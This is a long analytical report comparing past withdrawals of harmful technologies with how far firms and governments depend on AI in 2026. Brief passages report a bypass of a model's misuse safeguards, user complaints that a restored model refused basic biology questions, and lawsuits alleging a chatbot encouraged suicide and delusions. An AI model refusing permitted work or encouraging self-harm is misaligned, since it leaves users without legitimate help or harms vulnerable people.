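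Industry also warned that cutting sulphur dioxide from power plants to reduce acid rain could cost $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. The economist Dallas Burtraw thinks the fair comparison is between a forecast of $250 and an actual price of about $125. Part of the saving came from railway deregulation rather than the rule, because deregulation had made it cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from the western United States.

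Delay makes the comparison harder still. If companies get a rule postponed by arguing that it is too expensive, engineers may use the extra years to find a cheaper method. The original cost forecast then looks too high, although it might have been about right if the rule had taken effect immediately. But anyone who uses this argument to defend delay also has to show that the engineers would have kept working on the problem, which DuPont's did not do in the early 1980s.

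### Telling real dependence from claimed dependence

The price of a substitute is the easiest evidence to check, as long as the comparison covers the finished product. At the highest price in the Snell report, the vinyl chloride in a product containing ten pounds of PVC would have cost 53 cents more. If customers would have switched materials over 53 cents, they did not depend heavily on PVC. If they would have paid it, the industry was unlikely to collapse unless foreign producers with looser rules could undercut it. A new substitute's price can also be misleading, because it may fall as production grows or, as with nuclear power, rise.

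Another useful check is whether similar users in other countries already manage without the product. German households were using hydrocarbon refrigerators while American manufacturers were still turning to HFCs. But a method that works in one country may fail in another for reasons unrelated to engineering. In 1988 OSHA allowed factories to use power presses that start automatically once a sensor detects that the worker's hands are clear. These presses had worked well in western Europe. By 1994 hardly any American factory had adopted them, because OSHA required an outside body to certify each system and no organization was willing to do it, mainly for fear of lawsuits.

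Firms' internal documents can show whether the firms believed their own claims. GM's letters about alcohol are the clearest example. The Second Circuit found that the vinyl chloride industry kept European evidence of cancer in rats confidential, and the campaign group EWG has collected about 10,000 pages of documents from companies in the industry. Evidence that a company hid a danger is a good reason to distrust the company, but it doesn't show what a cleaner process would have cost. Engineering studies, research budgets and offers from suppliers are more useful for estimating that cost.

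Anyone who claims that there is no alternative should also state when the claim applies. In October 1974 OSHA had no evidence that any vinyl chloride or PVC plant had reached 1 ppm, so the manufacturers could truthfully say that nobody knew how to reach that level. But they were wrong to treat this as permanent. A regulator hearing such a claim should ask how long a replacement would take, what it would cost in the meantime, and whether anyone is working on it.

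## How long withdrawal took, and what explains the differences

Rich countries stopped supplying leaded road fuel, asbestos and CFCs at nearly the same time. The American ban on leaded fuel and the industrial countries' deadline for ending CFC production both took effect in 1996, and the British asbestos ban followed in 1999. But the first warnings about these products came up to 76 years apart, so any figure for how long people took to act depends heavily on when the count starts.

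| | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | CFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First credible warning | 1922 | 1898 | 1974 | 1965 |
| Broadly accepted evidence | 1979 | 1964 | 1988 | 2007 |
| First binding limit | 1979 | 1931 | 1978 | 2005 |
| End of main use in leading countries | 1996 (US) | 1999 (Britain) | 1996 (industrial countries) | Open |
| End of use worldwide | 2021 (road fuel) | Open | 2010 (with exemptions) | Open |
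| *Years from warning to end of main use* | 74 | 101 | 22 | 61 so far |
| *Years from accepted evidence to end of main use* | 17 | 35 | 8 | 19 so far |

The end dates show when new supply stopped, not when people stopped using existing products. "Open" means that new supply had not stopped by December 2026.

### Why these dates

**Leaded gasoline.** University scientists warned GM in 1922, before public sales began. People had known for much longer that lead was poisonous, but nobody could warn about leaded exhaust before the fuel existed. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings about Environment & Health Hazards* (Gee, 2012) quotes Benjamin Franklin's complaint that the idea that lead was harmful was already at least 60 years old.

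A 2013 presentation of work by Harremoës and colleagues dates the evidence of brain damage in children to 1979, when Needleman published his study of children's teeth. Some scientists continued to dispute the evidence, so that date is more likely too early than too late. The first national limit took effect in October 1979. Several American cities and states had banned leaded fuel in the 1920s, but those bans did not last.

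A few late countries determined when leaded gasoline use ended worldwide. *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* (Kannampilly, 2021) reports that the United States, China and India had stopped using it before UNEP began its campaign in 2002. Most of Africa had stopped by 2006 and most of the Asia-Pacific region by 2007, according to Fuels and Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*. Algeria stopped in 2021. Small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

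**Asbestos.** The first warning is Deane's report of 1898. The date of accepted evidence is harder to choose, because researchers established the link with asbestosis in 1930, with lung cancer in 1955 and with mesothelioma by 1964. The table uses 1964 because mesothelioma could follow a few months' exposure, which was a much stronger reason to stop using asbestos altogether. The asbestosis study concerned people who had breathed factory dust for years, and its findings suggested cleaning the air. Starting from 1930 would make the lag 69 years instead of 35.

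Britain introduced its first asbestos dust rules in 1931. Gee notes that as late as 1967, an article in the medical journal *The Lancet* called a ban "ludicrous" and argued that asbestos "can save more lives than it could possibly endanger". Britain adopted a full ban in 1998, 100 years after Deane's report, and it took effect in 1999. Many countries still allow asbestos, so the worldwide lag can't yet be measured.

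**CFCs.** Molina and Rowland published their warning in 1974, although Harremoës and colleagues mention that scientists may have missed earlier clues. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, which was an early binding limit on a large use. By March 1988 researchers had linked chlorine to the ozone hole and measured ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. The worldwide date of 2010 is the treaty's deadline for developing countries, and it is approximate because some exemptions continued and Chinese factories later made CFC-11 illegally.

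**Fossil fuels.** Scientists understood the basic mechanism of warming in the nineteenth century, but the 1965 report put the problem before a US president. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it called this very likely. The presentation on Harremoës and colleagues' work ranks the 2001 judgement with the standard of proof in civil courts, and the 2007 one higher, as "reasonable certainty". Counting from 2007 gives 19 years so far, and counting from the Charney report of 1979 would give 47. But the Charney report was a forecast, and the dates for the other three technologies rest on measured harm.

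The first binding limits on greenhouse gas emissions came in 2005, when the European Union began to cap emissions from power plants and factories and the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, came into force. Britain closed its last coal power plant in 2024, but it still uses coal for other purposes and still burns oil and gas.

### How the starting point changes the answer

Both ways of counting are biased. People identify the first credible warning after they know it was right. The scientists who wrote to GM in 1922 had good reasons to worry but no measurements of exhaust in city streets. Counting from their letters therefore exaggerates how long people ignored strong evidence.

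Counting from accepted evidence has the opposite fault, because it makes withdrawal look faster when companies have delayed the evidence. For about forty years, most research on the safety of leaded gasoline came from people the industry paid. If independent scientists had done Needleman's study in 1950, the measured lag might have been much longer than 17 years, even though the public would have been no worse off.

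In all three completed cases, most of the time to withdrawal passed between the warning and accepted evidence: 57 of 74 years for lead, 66 of 101 for asbestos and 14 of 22 for CFCs. In all four cases, governments set the first binding limit no later than the year the evidence was accepted, and sometimes earlier.

Counted from the first lasting limit, withdrawal took 17 years for lead and 18 for CFCs. The large difference between them arose earlier, because governments took 57 years to set that limit for lead and only 4 for CFCs. Asbestos took 68 years from its first limit, but Britain hardly enforced its early rules.

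The length of the lag also depends on the end date chosen. Most of the lead had gone from American gasoline by January 1986, when the limit fell to 0.1 grams per leaded gallon. If that is the end date, withdrawing lead took 7 years from when the evidence was accepted, slightly less than for CFCs. For asbestos, using the American ban of 2024 instead of the British one would raise the lag from 35 years to 60, although American use had almost disappeared long before.

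The waits probably differed partly because the warnings came in different periods. In 1925 the US Surgeon General had no legal power to restrict leaded gasoline, even if it proved harmful. That year, Yandell Henderson predicted that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use" before the public and the government noticed the damage (quoted in Gee). By the time Molina and Rowland published their warning, the United States had an environmental agency and a strong law on air pollution. The same new institutions also dealt with lead and asbestos, which helps explain why all three withdrawals ended in the 1990s.

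### Six possible explanations

The table compares the technologies on six features that might explain the speed of withdrawal. The last row shows whether companies that made or sold the harmful product expected to profit from restrictions on it.

| | Leaded gasoline | Asbestos | CFCs | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Known by 1921 | Available for most uses by the 1970s | Cheap for sprays; slower for cooling | Mostly expensive until the 2010s |
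| Life of equipment | Cars, 10–20 years | Buildings, many decades | Refrigerators, 10–20 years | Power plants, about 45 years |
| Delay before harm shows | Years, and hard to notice | 10–40 years | Decades, but ozone loss was measurable sooner | Decades |
| Number of producers | One main seller of the additive, many refiners | Many mines and manufacturers | A few chemical companies | Very many, some owned by governments |
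| Who bears the harm | The public, especially children | Mostly workers | Everyone | Everyone, especially later generations |
| Producers who gain from limits | Some large refiners | Hardly any | DuPont and other large producers | Few |

Two of these features fit all four cases reasonably well, and the first is the availability of substitutes. No leading country ended the main use of any of these products until it had an affordable replacement for most purposes. But having a substitute was clearly not enough to end a product's use, since GM knew of alternatives to lead in 1921 and builders kept buying asbestos when they could have used other materials.

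Policy also partly determines the supply of substitutes. Harremoës and colleagues' work, as presented in 2013, supports the argument that these products held back alternatives for decades because their prices did not include the harm they caused. Research on CFC substitutes grew rapidly only after the Montreal Protocol.

The other feature that fits these differences is whether some producers stood to gain from withdrawal. DuPont and several large refiners did, but asbestos companies did not, and few oil or coal companies do now. These gains also depended on regulation, because DuPont's substitutes and the refiners' new equipment were worth much more if governments restricted the old products. An early limit may therefore give some companies a reason to support further limits.

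The remaining four features each fail in at least one case:

- *The life of equipment* helps to explain why lead disappeared gradually as drivers replaced their cars, and why fossil fuels are taking so long. It explains little about asbestos, because an old asbestos roof does not force anyone to put asbestos in a new building.
- *The delay before harm shows* fits asbestos well. But most of the skin cancers from ozone loss were still decades away when governments restricted CFCs.
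- *The number of producers* fits CFCs and fossil fuels. Yet a single company dominated the sale of tetraethyllead, and this made it easier for the industry to control the research.
- *Who bears the harm* cannot explain why CFCs went quickly and fossil fuels did not, since both harm people all over the world and people not yet born.

In the preface to the work of Harremoës and colleagues, Jiménez Beltrán suggests that a lack of political will delayed action even more than a lack of trustworthy information. That is plausible, but if the only evidence of political will is that a government acted, political will cannot explain why one government acted sooner than another.

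Four cases are too few to settle which features caused the differences. Suppose we call lead and CFCs fast and the other two slow, and compare all four on six features that have nothing to do with speed. If each feature has an even chance of matching each case's fast or slow label, it has a 1 in 16 chance of matching all four. The chance that at least one of the six does so is about 32%. The real risk of a false match is higher, because whoever judges the features already knows how long each withdrawal took.

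Comparisons within a single case are more convincing than comparisons between cases, because more of the circumstances stay the same. For example, under the same treaty, electronics makers gave up CFCs faster than refrigerator makers, whose products were built around the chemicals. This is better evidence that equipment affects the speed of withdrawal than any comparison between CFCs and coal.

### Hazards chosen because they were real

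Lead, asbestos, CFCs and fossil fuels are all in this history because they turned out to be harmful. Most collections of such cases have the same bias. The European Environment Agency's two *Late Lessons* volumes (2001 and 2013), a series begun by Harremoës and colleagues, contain 34 case studies. The second volume acknowledges that most of these are "false negatives", meaning hazards that people were warned about early but failed to act on. Such a collection can show how delay happens, but not how often early warnings are right.

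For the first volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that proved unnecessary, but received no suitable ones. In the second volume, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* reports Hansen and Tickner's systematic search for such examples. They read the literature on over-regulation, interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and listed 88 alleged false alarms. They then checked each against scientific reviews, preferring those by international bodies.

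To count as a false alarm, a case had to meet two conditions. Regulators must have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", or 67%, that the risk did not exist. This is how the 88 cases divide:

| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and cancer |
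| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner classed two of the alleged false alarms on the list, ozone loss and global warming, as real. The other three confirmed false alarms were food irradiation, a 1976 campaign to vaccinate all Americans against swine flu, and a decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned.

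Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count is good evidence that critics of regulation often choose bad examples, but it does not show what share of regulations are mistaken, because they did not start from a sample of regulations. The result also depends on the 32 uncertain cases. Where there is a clear answer about the risk originally suspected, it was real in 28 cases and false in 4. If every uncertain case turned out harmless, and regulators had acted in all of them, there would be 36 false alarms.

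Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the researchers called some risks real without evidence of actual harm. Cox says, for example, that they treated cautious upper estimates as true values and treated disputed statistical links as proven causes. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that food regulators generally consider safe. Its inclusion supports Cox's objection. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently.

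Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* describes how the sociologist Allan Mazur examined 31 public warnings about technology from 1948 to 1971, not only those about hazards known to be real, and judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken. This error rate is much higher, but Mazur counted warnings whether or not a government acted on them. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were more often right than those from officials or campaigners. By that test, the scientists' letters of 1922 deserved more attention than most warnings, while Deane's report, written by a government inspector, would have seemed less reliable than it was.

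The harm a false alarm does depends on what people have to give up. The saccharin alarm did little harm because the government required only a warning label, and other sweeteners were available. The swine flu alarm was more serious because the vaccination campaign had reached about 40 million people when officials suspended it over a rare nerve disease, and the expected epidemic never came. None of the four confirmed false alarms involved withdrawing a product on which much of the economy depended, so we can learn little from them about how much harm such a mistake would do.

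Nuclear power may be a better guide to that. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) summarises Jeffrey Heninger's case studies of valuable technologies that people held back. It attributes a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants to safety rules. Hansen and Tickner think economic problems did more damage. Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, power companies had already delayed most of their planned reactors, because borrowing was expensive and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. They also point to accidents and radioactive waste as real risks. But if safety rules were even partly to blame, excessive caution about nuclear power prolonged dependence on coal, because more nuclear plants would have reduced its use.

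### Thalidomide, a product people could easily give up

Collections of slow withdrawals also leave out products that were withdrawn quickly, such as thalidomide, a sedative that the German company Grünenthal launched as non-toxic in November 1957. It sold in 46 countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015).

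On 16 November 1961 the paediatrician Widukind Lenz wrote to Grünenthal about the link between thalidomide and birth defects. By the end of the month the drug was off the German and British markets, and most other countries had withdrawn it by 1962. Nobody had yet proved the link in the laboratory when the first withdrawals happened. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, researchers first published evidence of birth defects in animals in April 1962, and a leading expert still doubted the link that month. The strongest proof came when the epidemic of birth defects ended after the withdrawal.

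Thalidomide was fairly easy to withdraw. Patients owned no equipment that depended on it, and doctors could prescribe other sedatives, although those were more dangerous in overdose. The birth defects also appeared within months, and were otherwise so rare that William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, began to suspect the drug after delivering three affected babies in five weeks.

Here too, the lag depends on the starting point. Withdrawal came about two weeks after Lenz's letter, five months after McBride suspected the drug in June 1961, and almost five years after the first known case, in December 1956. That child's father worked for Grünenthal and had taken samples home.

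The company responded much more slowly to evidence that thalidomide damaged nerves. Doctors and pharmacists began reporting side effects in April 1959. When a neurologist asked about nerve damage that October, Grünenthal replied that it knew of no such effects. By the end of May 1961 there were at least 1,300 cases, and even then the company only took steps to restrict the drug to prescription. In the United States, where thalidomide was not yet on sale, the same reports helped persuade Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration, to delay approval.

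Patients could have switched to another sedative as easily in 1959 as in 1961, but by November 1961 the harm was much worse and harder to deny. Low dependence allowed Grünenthal to withdraw thalidomide within two weeks, but it had not led the company to act on the earlier warnings.

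## How far firms and public services depend on AI in 2026

In August 2026, 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Neither figure measures how much they would lose by stopping. An employee may ask a chatbot questions every day that a search engine could answer almost as well, while a hospital that uses AI for only one kind of scan may have nobody left who can read those scans without it.

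The loss also depends on what becomes unavailable. Suppose a law firm uses one of Anthropic's Claude models to summarise contracts. It could depend on any of these:

- *a particular model*, if the firm has spent months testing instructions that work well only with that version
- *a supplier*, if contracts, security approvals and other software tie the firm to Anthropic, so that it could easily change to another Claude model but not to one from OpenAI or Google
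- *AI for a given task*, if its lawyers no longer have the time or skill to summarise the contracts themselves
- *AI in general*, if it uses AI for so many tasks that it could not operate without it.

A firm can rely heavily on AI for a task without relying much on any one supplier, just as a driver may need gasoline but not from a particular filling station. Users can switch models if only one is found to cause a harm, but if every model causes it, they can avoid it only by giving up AI for that task.

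### How many firms and workers use AI

The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. In the survey covering late September and early October 2026, 24.6% said yes, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, an analysis by the consultancy Kent Applied. In health care and social assistance, the share rose from 18.1% to 27.6%.

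Large firms use AI more than smaller ones. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the software developer Willison (2026) calculated that an average of 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, based on six of the bureau's surveys to early October. Longer comparisons are unreliable because the bureau keeps changing the question. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. Since 19 October 2026 it has asked about "Super Intelligence" because of a presidential order.

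Some surveys find much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used AI. The Census figure is probably lower partly because it includes many very small businesses and counts only recent use. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

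AI use also varies by industry. Gallup found that 44% of employees in technology used AI daily, compared with 29% in finance and 24% in professional services. In the other seven industries it tracked, the share was between 8% and 17%.

In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of British financial firms used AI. The firms rated 62% of their uses as low in importance to the business and 16% as high. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2025 that AI uses at 11 federal agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Such counts are a poor measure of dependence, since a single "use" may be a small trial or a system that handles every claim an agency receives.

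### Why use does not show the cost of stopping

Two hypothetical firms each had ten employees working 40 hours a week. AI then saved each employee 8 hours a week, so the same work took each firm 320 hours instead of 400. One firm kept all ten people and used the spare 80 hours for extra projects, while the other cut its staff to eight.

Suppose one firm uses the time AI saves to take on extra projects, while another uses it to have eight people do the work of ten. In a survey, employees at both firms would report that AI saved them time, 8 hours a week each at the first firm and 10 at the second. If both had to stop using AI, the first would give up its extra projects and go back to working as before. The second would have 400 hours of work a week and only 320 hours of labour, so it would have to hire two people or drop a fifth of its work.

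Changes in a firm's staffing are therefore a better clue to its dependence on AI than whether it uses AI. Tabarrok (2026, *AI and Employment*) reports that the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026 how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. About 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues also reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years.

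These answers suggest that few firms had reorganised their staff around AI by early 2026. But a firm that didn't replace people who left, or hired fewer than it would have without AI, might still report no change. The executives expected larger effects over the next three years, including a 0.7% cut in employment.

Most workers seem to have added AI to an existing way of working, and an old process is easier to go back to if most of it is still in place. In organisations that had adopted AI, 65% of employees told Gallup in May 2026 that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026), a separate Gallup article, reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, while most notice no change in collaboration or mental effort.

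Workers' dependence on AI may be concentrated in a small group of heavy users. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026. Of those who worked, 55% did not use AI regularly. Another 9% said it saved them at least eight hours a week, and they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. These savings are workers' own estimates and may be too high. If they are roughly right, suddenly losing AI would hardly affect most workers, but the heavy users would lose at least a fifth of a 40-hour week.

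### What AI companies have promised to spend

AI companies themselves depend on people continuing to use AI. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion in future commitments, mainly for computing and infrastructure, in documents for its planned sale of shares to the public. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) gives these details:

| Part of the commitments | Amount |
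|---|---|
| Due in the year after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
| Due by the end of 2030 | $447.5 billion |
| Subject to conditions or rights to terminate | $213.8 billion |
| Minimum payments to Google | $121.3 billion |
| Minimum payments to Amazon | $110 billion |

The amounts overlap, so they do not add up to the total. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion. At that rate it would earn about $68 billion a year, and the payments due in the next year alone would use up roughly all of it.

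Anthropic hasn't spent this money yet, so it isn't a sunk cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on an earlier filing, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. But apart from some exceptions in the contracts, Anthropic must make the minimum payments to Google and Amazon whether or not it uses the computers, so these payments affect its later decisions as a sunk cost would. If demand fell, Anthropic would do better to sell the computing power cheaply than to leave it idle.

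Some of Anthropic's computing commitments are much easier to leave than others. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a financial newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a contract that runs until May 2029. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. The payments remaining from December 2026 come to about $37.5 billion, but Anthropic could leave after paying less than $4 billion of that. The newsletter also describes a much longer commitment, a 20-year lease on a data centre in Kentucky. A headline total that includes both kinds of contract overstates how firmly Anthropic is committed.

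Other companies also have money at stake in these commitments. A business that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If people stopped using AI, Anthropic's suppliers and lenders could lose money too, as could the owners of power plants built for data centres. They would all have a reason to oppose withdrawal, although this would not make it harder for the law firm in the earlier example to do without AI.

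### Lost skills and skills never learned

Users can become more dependent on AI by forgetting how to work without it. The best-known evidence is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish clinics where doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

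The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months before the change and the three months after it:

| Examinations | Number of patients | Share with an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% means doctors working without AI found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per thousand. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 such examinations. If they had become worse at finding adenomas on their own, a clinic that stopped using the AI would have been worse off for a time than if it had never started.

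The study does not prove that AI caused the fall, because the doctors examined different patients in the two periods and other things may have changed. The clinics also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more rushed. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it three months earlier, although other trials have found that such tools raise detection. That suggests something besides lost skill had changed. The researchers also did not test whether detection recovered once doctors worked without AI for longer.

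Randomised experiments give firmer evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave some of nearly a thousand Turkish high school students access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without access, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this harm.

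*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a study done at Anthropic, found a similar effect among programmers. The researchers asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to learn an unfamiliar set of programming tools, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was also not significantly faster. Within that group, developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who let it write the code.

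Both experiments were too short to show what years of working with AI do to a profession. Skills that people never learn may be harder to restore than skills they have lost from lack of practice. An experienced doctor may need only some time without AI to regain a skill, but a hospital whose newer doctors always had AI would have to train them from the beginning and find someone who could still teach them.

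### Software and the suppliers behind it

Programmers can use AI to write software, or they can build software that uses AI whenever it runs. A payroll program that AI wrote would keep working if every AI model disappeared, though its owners might struggle to repair it if nobody understood the code. A customer service program that sends each question to an AI model would stop working immediately.

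Some developers are already reluctant to work without AI. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, has run experiments in which it randomly decides whether experienced developers may use AI for each task. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports that such experiments have become difficult to run. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were keeping some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI, even though the study paid them $50 an hour.

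These developers were reluctant to work without AI, but they had learned to program before AI assistants existed and could presumably have done the tasks more slowly without them. Still, the experiment shows that they valued AI assistance more than the payment on offer, which is better evidence of dependence than a count of how many developers use AI.

Many large companies could turn to another AI supplier, but switching may not be easy. DesignRush's *Fable 5 Shutdown Exposes Every Agency's AI Blind Spot* cites a survey by the investment firm a16z in which 81% of enterprises used three or more families of AI model. But a company may use one model for code, another for documents and a third for customer service, and have no tested backup for any of them.

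A company may also rely on a supplier it has never dealt with. For example, ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports that the data company Palantir built Claude into some of its defence work. A customer of such a company might not know which model it depended on until that model became unavailable. In the 2024 survey of British finance, three suppliers provided 44% of the outside AI models that firms named, and three provided 73% of the cloud computing. Firms that buy AI from different companies may therefore still depend on the same data centres.

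### What happened when users lost access

Several withdrawals and outages since 2023 offer more direct evidence, because people had to manage without something they had been using. Most of them removed only one model or supplier, so users could still turn to other AI.

| What users lost | When | Notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | August 2025, then February 2026 | None, then two weeks | Use newer OpenAI models |
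| Claude at US government agencies | From February 2026 | None for most, six months for the Pentagon | Change supplier |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | None | Use older Claude models or a rival's |
| ChatGPT and Claude together | A few hours in November 2025 | None | Wait, or use a service that still worked |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Four weeks in spring 2023 | None | Get around the block, or work without it |

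#### Two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It disabled both models for every customer the same day, as it explained in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The government believed somebody had found a way round Fable's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic thought the flaw was minor and said other users should not lose access because of it.

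Users went back to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 or to Anthropic's earlier Opus models, which The Next Web called a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work. Dozens of security executives signed a letter against the order. One of them, Chris Wysopal, argued that it hurt defenders as well as attackers, since companies used the models to find flaws in their own software (Roytburg 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*).

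In *Total Recall*, the consultancy Forrester nevertheless thought it unlikely that the suspension had much effect on businesses, since most had not yet built the models into their products. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public only three days before the order. The product was easy to replace, but hardly anyone had had time to depend on it. A model that firms had used for a year could be much harder to replace.

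Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with extra safeguards, which sent some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, some users complained that Fable now refused basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks. Subscribers also did not know how long they would keep full access. On 12 July Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI was winning users simply because of the uncertainty about Fable. If so, those users did not depend much on Anthropic.

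#### GPT-4o

Some people were strongly attached to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. Many users protested that the new model felt colder, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice. The company said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because people with free accounts could not choose it, but it suggests that most users had moved on. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would be hundreds of thousands of people.

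For this group, a newer model that did better on tests could not adequately replace the old one, because they valued the old model's manner. Their loss was more personal than economic. The case also shows that people may resist losing a product that others consider harmful. In November 2025, several families and users had sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicide and delusions.

#### The US government's order to stop using Claude

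The American government's dispute with Anthropic is a better test of dependence on a supplier. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump responded by telling most federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately. The Pentagon had six months to stop because Claude was already built into military platforms, PBS reported.

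A Pentagon memo of 6 March shows how far this reliance went. It covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, and gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their work for the department, according to CBS News. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reports that the memo also allowed exemptions beyond six months for critical national security work where "no viable alternative exists". Units that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risks. These exemptions resemble the ones granted for essential uses of CFCs.

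Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that technicians can replace one model with another on a classified network in minutes, but that retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. The Pentagon also had few replacements at first. Elon Musk's company xAI had an agreement to supply its Grok model for classified work, but ExecutiveGov cites doubts about whether Grok could do everything Claude did. Google's and OpenAI's models were available only on unclassified systems at the time.

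By mid-June, about three and a half months after the president's order, the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer rely on one AI provider. The department had an interest in making the change look easy, and its figure does not show how well the new arrangements worked or what they cost. The remaining third may also have been the hardest to move. Still, this is evidence that the dependence was real but limited, since a large organisation with sensitive systems could switch most of its AI workflows within months, although it had planned for some tasks to take longer.

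#### Chinese open-weight models

In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight AI models because they were cheap and easy to customise. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an *open-weight model*, so its developer cannot recall it. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor in their report, and warned that removing the models later would take years.

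Nobody has yet tested this forecast. Warnings about the cost of withdrawal usually come from people who oppose a ban, but the two chairs want restrictions and used the warning to argue for acting early. Removal could be slow because each company runs its own copies and would have to find and replace every one. A company that had trained a model further on its own data would also have to repeat that work with the replacement. But the Pentagon's experience suggests that companies could replace many of the models in months, especially those that perform ordinary tasks.

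#### Outages and Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A single outage can cut off several AI suppliers at once. On 18 November 2025 a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, and both ChatGPT and Claude became hard to reach. The worst of the disruption lasted about three hours. A firm that normally used ChatGPT and kept Claude as a backup might have lost access to both. A month earlier, a fault in one of Amazon's cloud regions had disrupted many online services, including the AI search engine Perplexity, over about 15 hours.

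These failures are evidence that services from competing AI companies can share a weak point, but they show little about how users would cope if AI were withdrawn permanently. Most users can postpone a task for an afternoon, even if they could not manage without AI for a month. Conversely, a firm with no backup may stop work on the first day but find another method within a week.

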